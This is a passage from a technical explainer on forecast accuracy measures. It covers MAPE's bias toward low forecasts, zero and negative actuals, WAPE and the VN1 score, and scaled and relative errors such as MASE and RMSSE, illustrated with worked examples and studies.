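When the series are uncorrelated, a high value in one often offsets a low value in the other. The total is then less uncertain relative to its size, and its best forecast is closer to its mean. This effect is stronger when the correlation is negative and weaker when it is positive. Only mean forecasts are guaranteed to sum to the matching forecast for the total, whatever the correlation.

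In practice, a firm may add up the shop forecasts anyway. A warehouse that stocked the sum of the two MAPE-optimal forecasts would hold 1.386 units, about a third of the average demand of 4. Adding more shops would not reduce the proportional shortfall, because every shop's forecast would be too low by the same proportion.

Kolassa compares requiring forecasts in a hierarchy to add up with requiring 95th percentiles to add up, which few statisticians would do. He states that MAPE-optimal forecasts in a hierarchy *never* add up. This is slightly too strong, because the optimal forecasts for two products would add up to the optimal forecast for their total if the products always sold in exactly the same proportion. Real products rarely do, however, and his recommendation to use squared error to evaluate forecasts that must add up is sound. He would also like researchers to work more on forecasting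 the whole joint distribution, from which a planner could derive the single number each decision requires.

### Models trained or chosen by MAPE

The software that fits a forecasting model to past data searches for whatever minimises the chosen measure. If that measure is the MAPE, the model will forecast low, even if nobody intended it to.

de Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues (2016), in *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models*, proved that fitting a model by MAPE is the same as fitting it by MAE with a weight of $1/|A|$ on each observation. Any software for median regression that accepts weights can therefore do it. To see the effect, they generated 1,000 training points and 1,000 test points from a wavy curve with random noise, and repeated this with the curve shifted further and further above zero. They fitted one model by MAE and another by MAPE each time, then calculated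 the MAPE of both on the test points:

| Upward shift of the curve | Test MAPE of the model fitted by MAE | Test MAPE of the model fitted by MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128.6% | 94.1% |
| 0.1 | 187.8% | 100.1% |
| 0.5 | 72.3% | 57.5% |
| 1 | 51.4% | 39.5% |
| 2.5 | 10.6% | 11.0% |
| 10 | 2.39% | 2.40% |

The curves fitted by MAPE lay closer to zero than those fitted by MAE. Where the outcomes could be either positive or negative, the curve fitted by MAPE was almost exactly zero, which gives an error of 100%. Its apparent success in the first two rows is therefore not evidence of a better forecast, since forecasting zero for every point would have scored about the same. Once the data were well above zero, the two methods gave almost identical results. The model fitted by MAE was slightly ahead at a shift of 2.5, though a difference that small could easily be chance.

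The bias can also enter when an analyst uses the MAPE to choose between finished models, which is what Tofallis objects to. Jose gives an example with real data in *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation*. He extended the theory to two broad families of measures, one dividing by the actual and the other by the forecast, and derived the best forecasts for several common distributions. He then compared ways of combining stock analysts' forecasts into one. Methods that always give a lower result than the mean or median of the forecasts generally scored better when he divided by the actual, and those that always give a higher result ranked better when he divided by the forecast.

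These results are a good reason not to train a model on squared error and then reject it for its MAPE. Such a model is trained to predict the mean, so a model that predicts lower values may have a lower MAPE even if its forecasts contain less information. Analysts can check for this by comparing total forecasts with total actuals for each candidate. If the model with the lowest MAPE has a total that is 20% too low, the choice of measure may be the reason.

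### The dispute over gaming

SAS warned in 2011 that people will deliberately lower their forecasts if a low MAPE is their only objective and they understand the mathematics. McKenzie (2011), in *Mean absolute percentage error and bias in economic forecasting*, used a theoretical model to show how forecasters whose losses depend on the absolute percentage error may bias their predictions downward.

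In *The Mythical Influence of Metric Asymmetry*, an opinion piece in Foresight (2025), Patrick Bower, a supply chain director and former consultant, calls it "objectively a falsehood" that people game the asymmetry of accuracy measures. He suspects that few people in sales and marketing know how their company calculates accuracy, and that fewer still could explain how one measure differs from another. He also argues that a biased forecast would cause them other problems, because forecasting too high leads to surplus stock and forecasting too low leads to poor customer service.

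Bower's main evidence comes from a consulting project about 20 years earlier, which examined demand forecasts at several businesses. All of them forecast too high, whichever accuracy measure they used. Bower attributes this to sales and marketing teams who believed in their own plans, and to planners who added up the expected effects of those plans without checking for overlap. He also found that some teams deliberately kept forecasts high to delay bad news or protect their budgets, and a few people deliberately forecast low to exceed expectations. He says none of this had to do with the accuracy measure.

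Other evidence supports him on the direction of the bias. Scheele, in *Using the right incentives to improve forecast accuracy*, reports that companies' demand forecasts are often systematically too high, and names incentive systems as one possible reason. In the same issue of Foresight as Bower's article, Paul Goodwin describes an analysis of about 147,000 company demand forecasts, in which people's adjustments to computer forecasts significantly reduced accuracy, especially when the adjustments were upward. If gaming the MAPE were the main influence on business forecasts, those forecasts should tend to be too low.

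But the measure may still have an effect when forecasts are too high. A sales team's optimism might raise a forecast by 30% while the use of MAPE lowers it by 10%, and only the net result would be visible. Separating the two effects would require comparing similar teams under different measures, or the same team before and after a change of measure. Bower's project covered firms with different measures, but he gives no figures on whether the size of the bias varied between them.

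His own examples also show that people skew forecasts when they have something to gain. Accuracy targets can have this effect too. At a software company described by Jørgensen, project leaders padded their estimates after the company began to reward accuracy. In laboratory experiments, people who forecast others' choices gave probabilities closer to 0 and 1 when the payment formula rewarded extreme answers. Researchers make the formula unusually clear to participants in such experiments, so the results show that people can respond to a scoring rule, but not that a typical sales team does.

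When nobody specifies a measure or a quantity, forecasters seem to follow their own habits. In *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009) compared economists' single forecasts of US growth and inflation with the probabilities they gave for different outcomes. Most of the single forecasts were close to the centre of the forecaster's own distribution, but those that deviated tended to present the economy more favourably. In an earlier version of the paper, they also found that people who gave favourable forecasts in one survey tended to do so in the next. This fits Bower's view that optimism influences forecasts more than the scoring formula does, although these forecasters were not trying to minimise a MAPE.

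Bower's experience conflicts with the theory less than his wording suggests. The theory describes someone who cares only about the MAPE, while most business forecasters have other goals and may not know the formula. Gaming also gains little when demand is predictable. In the lognormal example with a standard deviation of 10%, perfect gaming improves the expected APE by only 0.1 percentage points. Gaming is most tempting for erratic products, and when a bonus depends on the MAPE alone. Bower is probably right that it is not the main cause of biased business forecasts, but it might not stay rare if firms attached large bonuses to the MAPE. Foresight's editor, Mike Gilliland, was evidently not persuaded by Bower, since in the next issue he again described the MAPE as a possible incentive to forecast low.

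A firm can reduce the temptation to forecast low by adding a penalty for bias. Nicolas Vandeput's 2024 forecasting competition, also described in Foresight, ranked more than 250 participants and teams by the sum of a percentage MAE and the absolute percentage bias. Adding a similar penalty to the MAPE makes the unbiased forecast of 3.5 the best choice for the die. Its total score stays at 71.0%, while a constant forecast of 2 has a long-run bias of 42.9% of average demand, which raises its total to 94.5%. But the penalty is too small for a lognormal distribution with $\sigma=1$. Lowering the forecast slightly below the mean reduces the expected APE by more than twice as much as it adds to the bias, so a slightly low forecast still scores better.

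## Zero, near-zero and negative values

A percentage error only works if the actual value is well above zero. If the actual is exactly zero, the APE is undefined. If it is close to zero, the APE can be so large that one period determines the whole average. If the data change sign, the formula still gives a number, but it no longer measures the relative size of the error.

### Actual values of exactly zero

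If a shop expects to sell 5 umbrellas and sells none, its APE is 5 divided by 0, which is undefined. A correct forecast of zero gives 0 divided by 0, which is also undefined. Many values are zero in an intermittent series, such as sales of a spare part. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler tested the common accuracy measures on three example series that they stressed were not unusual. Zeros and similar problems ruled out every measure except one, which divides errors by those of a naive forecast.

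Some zeros should not be in the data. Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026), in *Phorecaster 365*, distinguish a true zero, recorded on a day when a shop was open and reporting fully, from zeros caused by a closed shop, an incomplete data feed or empty shelves. If a shop sold nothing because it was out of stock, a forecast of 5 may have matched demand. It makes sense to identify these zeros before choosing a formula.

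### Why the average may never settle

Small positive actuals cause a subtler problem. Suppose the outcome can be any positive number and its probability density at zero, $f(0)$, is positive, so that the chance of an outcome below a small amount $x$ is about $f(0)\,x$. The APE, written as a fraction, can exceed a number $t$ of 1 or more only if the forecast $F$ was too high:

$$\frac{F-A}{A}>t \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad A<\frac{F}{1+t}$$

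For large $t$, the probability of such an error is therefore

$$P(\text{APE}>t)\approx\frac{f(0)\,F}{1+t}$$

The probability that the APE exceeds $t$ falls only as $1/t$ for large $t$, so doubling $t$ roughly halves it. The expected APE is the area under the curve of this probability against $t$. The area up to $t$ grows like $f(0)\,F\ln(1+t)$, which has no limit, so the expected APE of any positive forecast is infinite.

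A sample MAPE is still finite, but more data do not make it more reliable. Suppose the actual is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 and the forecast is always 50. The APE then exceeds 1,000% in 4.5% of periods and 10,000% in 0.5%. Across repeated samples, the median MAPE is about 250% with 100 periods, 480% with 10,000 and 710% with a million. The largest error typically adds about 70 percentage points to the MAPE at all three sample sizes. The median APE, by contrast, settles at 41.4% as the sample grows.

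The same problem affected Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset, so a second run could have given the statistician an APE far from the published 25.8 million percent.

Rounding the actuals hides the problem but does not solve it, because the expected APE then depends on how finely they are rounded. If the actual is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100, a forecast of 50 has an expected APE of 191%. If the same quantity is recorded to one decimal place, starting at 0.1, the expected APE rises to 305%. The MAPE is safe when outcomes near zero are rare enough, as they are for national electricity demand or a lognormal distribution, whose density drops to zero very quickly as the outcome approaches zero.

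### Data that change sign

Suppose a company has revenue of 100 and costs of 101, for a profit of −1. It had forecast the revenue correctly but expected costs of 99, for a profit of 1. The APE of the profit forecast is 200%, although the cost forecast was only 2% off. If the company makes a profit of 20 the next year after forecasting 10, the APE is 50%, although the error is five times as large in money. Profit has a meaningful zero, unlike temperature in Celsius, but it is the difference between two large amounts, and a small profit is little indication of how hard those amounts were to forecast.

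Signed percentage errors can also have the wrong sign when the actual is negative. If the actual is −10 and the forecast is −5, the forecast was too high and the error (actual minus forecast) is −5. Dividing by −10 gives +50%, which looks like a forecast that was too low. Dividing by the absolute value of the actual corrects the sign, but the size of the percentage is still misleading. For profit, it is better to evaluate revenue and costs separately, or to report the error in money or as a share of revenue.

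Sales data can change sign too, because returns can exceed new sales. Kazemzadeh and Naderi keep the two separate for this reason, among others.

### Leaving out the zero periods

The simplest way to calculate MAPE from data with zeros is to drop the term for any period whose actual value is zero. Oracle's forecasting software Crystal Ball does this, according to its help page *MAPE*. Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2013) report in *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* that many commercial packages do the same.

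Oracle defines the number of periods, $n$, as "the total number of fitted points" and does not say whether the program reduces $n$ when it drops a term. If $n$ stays the same, every period with an actual value of zero counts as a perfect forecast.

Even with the right $n$, the forecasts for the dropped periods have no effect on the score. *Error measures* objects that when demand turns out to be zero, it matters a great deal to a manufacturer whether the forecast was 100 or 1,000. Dropping zeros can also reverse the MAPE's usual bias towards low forecasts. If a spare part sells one unit every fifth week and none in between, a forecast of one unit every week has a MAPE of 0%, even though a firm that ordered by it would buy five times as many parts as it sold.

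### A small constant in the denominator

Machine-learning software often replaces very small denominators with a fixed constant, $\varepsilon$. TorchMetrics' *Mean Absolute Percentage Error (MAPE)* gives the formula, as a fraction:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{|A_t-F_t|}{\max(\varepsilon,|A_t|)}$$

TorchMetrics takes its constant from scikit-learn. scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.mean_absolute_percentage_error* includes an example with actuals of 1, 0, 2.4 and 7 and forecasts of 1.2, 0.1, 2.4 and 8. The result is 112,589,990,684,262.48, which implies a constant of about $2.2\times10^{-16}$. Without the observation whose actual is zero, the MAPE would be 11.4%.

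Users can at least tell that something is wrong when the MAPE is absurdly large. A larger constant in the denominator gives a more plausible MAPE, but the value depends on the constant chosen. In scikit-learn's example, the MAPE is 259% with a constant of 0.01 and 11.1% with a constant of 1.

The constant can also determine which forecast is best. Suppose an item sells 100 units in 99 weeks out of 100 and none in the other, which nobody can predict. Forecasting zero every week gives a mean error of 99%. Forecasting 100 every week gives an error of $100/\varepsilon$ in the week without sales, so the mean is $1/\varepsilon$. With any constant below about 1, forecasting zero has the lower mean error. If the analyst drops the zero week instead, forecasting 100 is best, with a MAPE of 0%. Kolassa (2023), in *How We Deal with Zero Actuals Has a Huge Impact*, warned that the treatment of zeros affects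 both the size of the MAPE and the forecast that minimises it.

### Trimming, truncation and the arctangent

Analysts can also trim the largest errors (remove them) or truncate them (count every error above a limit as equal to the limit). The average then settles as data accumulate, but at a level that depends on the limit. With actuals spread evenly between 0 and 100 and a constant forecast of 50, the expected score is 50% if the limit is 100%, 105% if it is 500% and 246% if it is 10,000%. The choice of limit is arbitrary, as Prestwich and colleagues also note about trimming errors relative to a benchmark forecast.

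Kim and Kim (2016), in *A new metric of absolute percentage error for intermittent demand forecasts*, avoid choosing a limit. They picture a right-angled triangle in which one short side is the actual and the other is the absolute error. The APE is the slope of the longest side, and they use its angle instead:

$$\text{MAAPE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\arctan\left(\frac{|A_t-F_t|}{|A_t|}\right)$$

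As the actual approaches zero, the APE grows without limit, but its arctangent only approaches a right angle, or 1.571 radians. Small errors barely change. An APE of 10%, or 0.10, becomes 0.0997, while 100% becomes 0.785 and 1,000% becomes 1.471.

Mean arctangent absolute percentage error (MAAPE) is well behaved mathematically, but few managers will know how to interpret an average error of 0.4 radians. It also gives every positive forecast the maximum error when the actual is zero. A forecast of zero gets an error of 0.785, half the maximum, when there are sales, and 0 when there are none (if 0/0 counts as no error). If a forecaster cannot tell in advance which periods will have sales, and more than a third have none, forecasting zero every time gives a lower average error than any forecast that is always positive, even one that is exactly right whenever there are sales. This makes MAAPE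 a risky choice for the intermittent series it was designed for.

### Why the sMAPE does not help

The sMAPE is defined for an actual of zero as long as the forecast is positive, but the forecast then cancels out:

$$\frac{|0-F|}{(0+F)/2}=2=200\%$$

When the actual value is zero, forecasts of 1 and 1,000 both get the maximum score. Dividing by the forecast alone has the same defect, because every positive forecast then scores 100%.

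When more than half of the periods are zero, a forecast of zero always gives the lowest sMAPE, by the same reasoning as for the arctangent. Kolassa notes that zero is the best forecast under the sMAPE for sufficiently intermittent series, and that the best forecast for counts is always a whole number. A planner whose best estimate of average weekly sales is 1.4 units would therefore get a lower sMAPE by forecasting some whole number instead.

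The table adds a fourth period, with an actual of zero, to the three-period example (actuals of 100, 50 and 10; forecasts of 110, 40 and 20). It treats 0/0 as an error of zero.

| Treatment of the zero | Fourth forecast is 0 | Fourth forecast is 5 | Fourth forecast is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the period | 43.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| Denominator of at least 1 | 32.5% | 157.5% | 1,282.5% |
| Truncate each APE at 100% | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% |
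| Arctangent, in radians | 0.271 | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| sMAPE | 24.6% | 74.6% | 74.6% |

Only the constant in the denominator gives forecasts of 5 and 50 different scores, and it does so by making the fourth period's error far outweigh the others.

One way to repair the sMAPE is to add a term to its denominator, as Chen and Yang did in their 2004 working paper. With a term of 10, forecasts of 5 and 50 for an actual value of zero score 40% and 143%. However, this requires choosing the size of the term, and the score no longer depends only on the ratio of forecast to actual.

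Smyl's *Sparse-Proof sMAPE* (2025) proposed a newer modification for forecasts and actuals that are never negative, meant to handle both intermittent series and series with large values. Chen and Yang's measure and Smyl's are both abbreviated msMAPE, so the abbreviation alone does not identify the formula. Kolassa's commentary on the proposal, *Know Your Errors!* (2025), called for more simulation to find out how any error measure behaves in different situations. This is good advice for anyone considering a new measure. An analyst can generate an intermittent series with a known average, score that average and zero as forecasts, and see within minutes whether zero gets the better score.

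### Pooling the errors

A more thorough solution is to add up the errors and the actuals before dividing. This gives the weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE), the volume-weighted version of the MAPE that many businesses use:

$$\text{WAPE}=100\times\frac{\sum_{t}|A_t-F_t|}{\sum_{t}A_t}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $n$ shows that the WAPE is also the MAE divided by the average actual. If all the actuals are positive, multiplying and dividing each error by its own actual gives

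$$\text{WAPE}=\frac{\sum_{t}A_t\times\text{APE}_t}{\sum_{t}A_t}$$

so the WAPE is an average of the APEs in which each period counts in proportion to its actual. In the three-period example, the weights are 62.5%, 31.25% and 6.25%, and the APEs are 10%, 20% and 100%. Each period contributes 6.25 percentage points, for a WAPE of 18.75%, against a MAPE of 43.3%. The contributions are equal because every forecast missed by 10 units.

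A period with no sales adds its error to the numerator of the WAPE and nothing to the denominator. With the fourth period included, the WAPE is 21.9% if the fourth forecast is 5 and 50% if it is 50. If no actuals are negative, the WAPE is undefined only when all of them are zero. If the actuals include both positive and negative values, their total can be close to zero. For example, actuals of 50 and −49 with errors of 5 each give a WAPE of 1,000%. Dividing by the sum of the absolute actuals instead gives 10.1%.

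When WAPE is pooled over many products, the high-selling ones dominate. Suppose one product sells 10,000 units with an error of 5%, and ten others sell 10 units each with errors of 100%. The pooled WAPE is 5.9%, while the average of the eleven individual WAPEs is 91.4%. The pooled figure better reflects how many units the firm misjudged, and the average better reflects how well it forecasts a typical product. However, the average reintroduces division by zero for any product that had no sales during the evaluation. A report that gives "the WAPE" for a product range should state which of the two it is.

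Pooling also requires a common unit. Adding unit counts of screws and engines makes little sense, and Kazemzadeh and Naderi caution that a total count of different medicines is only a commercial reporting convention. Multiplying each product's errors and actuals by its price expresses them all in money. *Error measures* suggests cost or profit margin as alternative weights, provided the whole organisation agrees on one.

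### When forecasting zero wins

The WAPE's denominator depends only on the actuals, so the WAPE ranks forecasts of the same actuals exactly as the MAE does. It is therefore lowest when the forecast is the median, which is zero for many intermittent series. Morlidge, in an article reprinted in *Forecasting Performance Evaluation and Reporting*, points out that if at least half of the actuals are zero, forecasting zero every time gives the lowest average absolute error, however large the other values are.

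When average sales are low, a forecast of zero can have a lower WAPE than a forecast of the true average. A forecast of zero always has a WAPE of 100%. If sales follow a Poisson distribution with an average $\mu$ below 1, forecasting $\mu$ has a long-run WAPE of $200e^{-\mu}$ percent. *Error measures* illustrates the problem with averages of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05 units per period, for which this formula gives 110%, 148% and 190%.

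Prestwich and colleagues tested this on artificial demand that occurred in about one period in five, nearly always for a single unit. They compared exponential smoothing (a weighted average of past demand in which recent periods count more), a version of Croston's method (which forecasts the size of orders and the time between them separately) and a constant forecast of zero. These are the results over 100,000 periods, with the best settings for each measure:

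| Measure | Exponential smoothing | Croston's method | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE without the zero periods | 79.8% | 80.1% | 100% |
| MAE | 0.321 | 0.318 | 0.201 |
| Mean squared error | 0.169 | 0.163 | 0.202 |
| Percentage distance from the true average demand | 36.9% | 16.0% | 100% |

Average demand was about 0.2, so the MAEs correspond to WAPEs of roughly 160%, 158% and 100%, and the constant zero forecast is easily the best. When the zero periods are excluded, exponential smoothing comes out slightly ahead on MAPE, although Croston's forecasts were much closer to the true average.

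The last row shows the researchers' own solution, which is to compare each forecast with the average of the process that generates demand instead of the demand in that period. The denominator is then zero only if there is never any demand. This works well in simulations, where the average is known. With real data, the evaluator has to estimate it, for example with a moving average, and the score then favours forecasts that resemble that estimate.

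Prestwich and colleagues judged the measures by whether they ranked Croston's method first and a constant forecast of zero last, and they acknowledge that this ranking is an assumption. Mean squared error also failed this test in some simulations where demand came in streaks. But recent demand helps to predict the next period during a streak, so exponential smoothing may have been the better method there, which makes the result weak evidence against squared error. The case against judging intermittent forecasts by the WAPE alone is much stronger, because it follows from the mathematics and does not depend on which method ought to win.

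### The VN1 score

A simple remedy is to report bias next to the pooled error, as SAP (2016) advises anyone who uses the MAE, the MAPE or the WAPE to do. Nicolas Vandeput's VN1 competition of 2024 combined the two in a single score. Entrants forecast 13 weeks of sales for more than 15,000 combinations of product and location. Vandeput gives the formula in Foresight's *Issue 77* (2025). In the notation used here, with sums over all combinations and weeks, it is

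$$\text{Score}=\frac{\sum|F-A|}{\sum A}+\frac{\left|\sum(F-A)\right|}{\sum A}$$

The first part is the pooled WAPE, and the second is the absolute bias as a share of total sales. The three-period example scores 18.75% + 6.25% = 25%.

The bias term removes the advantage of forecasting zero. A constant zero scores 100% + 100% = 200%, while forecasting the true average of a Poisson series with 0.6 sales per period scores about 110% in the long run. For a single long series, no constant forecast can beat the average. Moving a constant forecast toward the average shrinks the bias by the distance moved and raises the MAE by at most the same amount, so the score cannot get worse.

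When the score pools thousands of products, this guarantee does not hold for each one, because biases in opposite directions cancel. A forecaster could lower forecasts for rarely sold products towards zero and raise forecasts for steady sellers by the same total number of units. The pooled bias would stay the same, and the expected absolute error would fall at first. A firm that sets stock levels product by product should therefore check the bias of each product, or at least of groups of similar products.

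The winning team scored 46.4%. The naive forecast, which repeats the last observed sales, scored 50.7%, and an entrant who submitted it finished 12th out of more than 250. A 12-week moving average scored 80.5%. Vandeput says it did worse than the naive forecast mainly because it included the busy weeks at the end of the year and so predicted too much for January to March. The single score does not show how much of the 80.5% was bias. Since the bias can never exceed the total absolute error, the winner's WAPE could have been anywhere from 23.2% to 46.4%. Publishing the two parts separately would have shown the exact figure. Vandeput calls the score the best compromise he can think of, and is considering a version for the next competition that weights each product by its value.

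## Scaled and relative errors

The WAPE adjusts for the scale of a series but not for how hard it is to forecast. Suppose two products each sell 100 units a week on average. One always sells between 95 and 105, while the other varies between 50 and 150. An average error of 10 units gives both a WAPE of 10%, although an error of that size is poor for the steady product and may be good for the erratic one.

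Scaled and relative errors divide the forecast error by the error of a simple benchmark instead of by the actual value. The benchmark is usually the naive forecast that the next value will equal the last. An error of 10 units is then small if the naive forecast typically misses by 40, and large if it typically misses by 3.

These measures also work on scales without a true zero, because the numerator and denominator are both differences. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies both by 1.8 and leaves the ratio unchanged. The measures also work with negative values, such as losses in a series of profits.

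### The mean absolute scaled error

Hyndman and Koehler proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) in 2006. For $n$ past values and $h$ forecasts, it is

$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\dfrac{1}{h}\displaystyle\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}|A_t-F_t|}{\dfrac{1}{n-1}\displaystyle\sum_{t=2}^{n}|A_t-A_{t-1}|}$$

The numerator is the MAE of the forecasts. The denominator is the average error of one-period-ahead naive forecasts on the past data.

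If past sales were 80, 100, 60 and 90, the naive forecast would have missed by 20, 40 and 30 units, an average of 30. New forecasts that miss by 10 units each would have a MASE of 10/30, or 0.33.

Hyndman and Koehler tested accuracy measures on three ordinary series, and only MASE could be used on all of them. Two of the series, the monthly stock returns of Walt Disney and the sales of a lubricant, contained zeros. The third, from the M3-competition, had no zeros but sometimes had the same value twice in a row. The naive forecast is then exactly right, so any measure that divides by the naive error of a single period divides by zero. MASE divides by the average size of the naive errors over the whole history, so it is undefined only if every past value is the same.

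On this evidence, *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* recommended scaled errors as the standard way to compare accuracy across series. The evidence is good support for the claim that scaled errors can nearly always be calculated, but it doesn't establish whether their average over many series is a fair summary, a question later critics took up.

### Seasonal series

For seasonal data, the last value is often a bad forecast of the next one. A toy shop's January sales say little about December. The seasonal form of MASE therefore uses the value from the same point in the previous cycle, $m$ periods earlier, and the denominator becomes

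$$\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{n}|A_t-A_{t-m}|$$

Yohou's *Forecast Accuracy*, a guide to a forecasting library, suggests $m=7$ for daily data with a weekly pattern and $m=12$ for monthly data with a yearly one.

The choice of $m$ can change the score greatly. Suppose a shop's quarterly sales over two years were 100, 120, 80, 200, 110, 126, 84 and 220. Sales changed by 66.3 units on average from one quarter to the next, but by only 10 from one quarter to the same quarter a year later. A model that misses by 8 units on average has a MASE of 0.12 with $m=1$ and 0.80 with $m=4$. Yohou's default is $m=1$, so a user who forgets to change it may overrate an ordinary seasonal model.

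The number of terms in the average also has to change. Deep and Shallow's blog post *Forecast error measures* (2020) allows for a seasonal lag but still divides by $n-1$. The example has only four year-on-year changes, so dividing their sum by seven instead of four would raise the score from 0.80 to 1.40.

### How to read values around 1

The score divides the model's errors in the evaluation period by the seasonal naive forecast's errors on past data. Yohou's guide gives the usual interpretation, that a score of 0.8 means errors 20% smaller than those of the seasonal naive forecast and a score above 1 means larger ones. This is not quite right, because the two periods may differ in difficulty.

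In the example with past sales of 80, 100, 60 and 90, suppose the next three values are 92, 91 and 93. A naive forecast that repeats the latest value each time misses by 2, 1 and 2 units. A model that misses by 10 units every time has a MASE of 0.33, although its errors are on average six times as large as the naive forecast's.

The opposite mistake, reading a MASE above 1 as a sign of a poor forecast, is more common with forecasts several periods ahead, because the denominator contains only one-period errors. Suppose a series is a random walk, in which each value equals the last plus an independent, normally distributed change with a mean of zero. Nobody can forecast such a series better than the naive method does. The naive method's average error $h$ periods ahead is $\sqrt{h}$ times its average error one period ahead, so its expected MASE is about 3.5 at 12 months and about 2.4 averaged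 over horizons from 1 to 12 months. A forecaster with a MASE of 2.4 over those horizons may therefore have done as well as anyone could.

Hyndman and Koehler interpreted a value of 2 in their M3 results to mean that the forecast errors were about twice as large as the naive method's one-period errors on past data. This did not imply that the method was less accurate than the naive forecast.

Values below 1 also need context because, as Morlidge points out, ratios of a model's errors to naive errors have natural lower bounds. If sales vary randomly around a constant average, each naive error combines the random variation of two periods, while the error from forecasting the true average includes the variation of only one. With normally distributed sales, the best possible one-period forecast then has a MASE of about $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. A target of 0.5 would be unattainable for such a product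 but may be easy to meet for one with a strong trend.

The simplest safeguard is to report the naive forecast's MASE over the evaluation period beside the model's. Both have the same denominator, which cancels when the reader divides one by the other.

### The squared version in the M5 competition

The M5 competition of 2020 asked for forecasts of Walmart's daily unit sales over 28 days. Many products sold nothing on most days, so the organisers did not want a measure based on absolute errors, which favours forecasts close to zero. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, explain that the aim was to forecast average sales and that squared errors reward the mean. They used the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE):

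$$\text{RMSSE}=\sqrt{\frac{\dfrac{1}{h}\displaystyle\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}(A_t-F_t)^2}{\dfrac{1}{n-1}\displaystyle\sum_{t=2}^{n}(A_t-A_{t-1})^2}}$$

For past sales of 80, 100, 60 and 90, the squared naive errors are 400, 1,600 and 900, with a mean of 966.7. If every forecast misses by 10 units, the RMSSE is the square root of 100/966.7, or 0.32.

The organisers calculated the denominator from each product's first sale onward, because many products joined the range partway through the data. If the analyst included 96 days of zeros before the four sales figures in the example, the long run of perfect naive forecasts would shrink the denominator and raise the RMSSE from 0.32 to 1.03.

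The organisers averaged RMSSE across the 42,840 series, which included totals for stores, states and product categories, weighting each series by its dollar sales in the 28 days before the forecast period. A large error on a product with little revenue therefore had little effect on the ranking. An unweighted average would have counted every series equally, which few retailers would want.

With a single forecast per series, the square root cancels the square, and the RMSSE is an absolute error divided by a constant, so forecasting the median again minimizes its expected value. This effect should be much weaker with 28 forecasts per series. An analyst who has only one or two forecasts per series and wants to forecast the mean should average the squared scaled errors and take the root at the end, if at all.

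### Relative errors in the same period

Relative errors use a benchmark's error in the same period as the denominator. Armstrong and Collopy proposed the relative absolute error (RAE) in 1992:

$$\text{RAE}_t=\frac{|A_t-F_t|}{|A_t-B_t|}$$

where $B_t$ is the benchmark's forecast, in their case the naive one. If the model forecasts 120, the benchmark 105 and the actual is 115, the RAE is 5/10, or 0.50. Dividing both errors by the actual would not change the result, so the RAE is also the ratio of the two APEs.

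Using the same period for both errors helps because a strike or heatwave that makes one month unusually hard to forecast affects the benchmark as well. But the benchmark is sometimes right by luck, and its error is then zero or nearly so, which makes the RAE infinite or enormous. If both errors are normally distributed around zero, their ratio has such heavy tails that it has no mean, so an average of RAEs would never converge, however many forecasts the analyst collected.

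Armstrong and Collopy therefore replaced values below 0.01 with 0.01 and values above 10 with 10, and summarised the results with the median or the geometric mean. The geometric mean is the $n$th root of the product of $n$ values. They recommended the geometric mean for tuning a model, because it responds to small improvements, and the median for choosing between methods on a small number of series.

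Their results support relative errors less firmly than the averages suggest. When they compared rankings of methods across subsamples, the average correlation was 0.53 for the geometric mean of the RAEs, 0.58 for the median and 0.50 for the MAPE. But the relative errors' advantage came entirely from annual data. On quarterly data, the MAPE gave correlations of 0.59 and 0.61 at the two horizons tested, compared with 0.38 and 0.17 for the geometric mean and 0.39 and 0.43 for the median.

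The geometric mean is also sensitive to lucky hits. If one of ten forecasts is exactly right and the analyst counts its RAE as 0.01, the geometric mean is 37% lower than if that RAE were 1. More generally, the geometric mean favours models with many small errors and a few large ones. Suppose a benchmark misses by 5 units twice, while a model misses by 1 and then by 16. The model's RAEs are 0.2 and 3.2. Their geometric mean is 0.8, which looks like a 20% improvement, but the model's MAE is 8.5, 70% higher than the benchmark's.

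### The ratio of two MAEs

That problem disappears within a series if the analyst averages the errors before dividing. The result is the ratio of the model's MAE to the benchmark's MAE over the same periods:

$$r=\frac{\text{MAE of the model}}{\text{MAE of the benchmark}}$$

In the last example, $r$ is 8.5/5, or 1.7. An $r$ of 0.8 would mean that the model's average error was 20% smaller than the benchmark's. The ratio of the two WAPEs also equals $r$, since both have the same total sales in the denominator.

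Armstrong and Collopy tested this ratio as "cumulative RAE", adding up the errors over the whole forecast horizon of each series. Extreme values, below 0.01 or above 10, made up 2.1% to 4.1% of the single-period ratios, but only 0.3% of the cumulative ratios for annual series and 0.7% for quarterly ones. The rankings were almost identical to those from Theil's U2, an older measure that is popular with economists and compares RMSEs instead of MAEs.

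Hyndman and Koehler objected that the ratio requires several forecasts of the same series. A competition like M3 has only one forecast per series at each horizon, so the ratio at a given horizon is an RAE and has the same problems. MASE avoids this limitation because its denominator comes from the series' history.

### Halving one error and doubling another

The best-known criticism of MASE concerns the average over many series. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, showed that when an analyst pools all the scaled errors, the result is a weighted arithmetic mean of MAE ratios. If series $i$ has $n_i$ forecasts and $r_i$ is its MAE divided by the naive method's MAE on past data, then

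$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\sum_i n_i r_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

Suppose a model halves the naive error on one series and doubles it on another, with equally many forecasts of each. The ratios are 1/2 and 2, and their mean is 1.25, so the naive forecast appears better. Davydenko and Fildes consider this a bias towards the benchmark, since halving an error lowers the ratio by only 0.5 while doubling it raises the ratio by 1. If the model were the benchmark instead, the ratios would be 2 and 1/2, their mean would again be 1.25, and the model would appear better.

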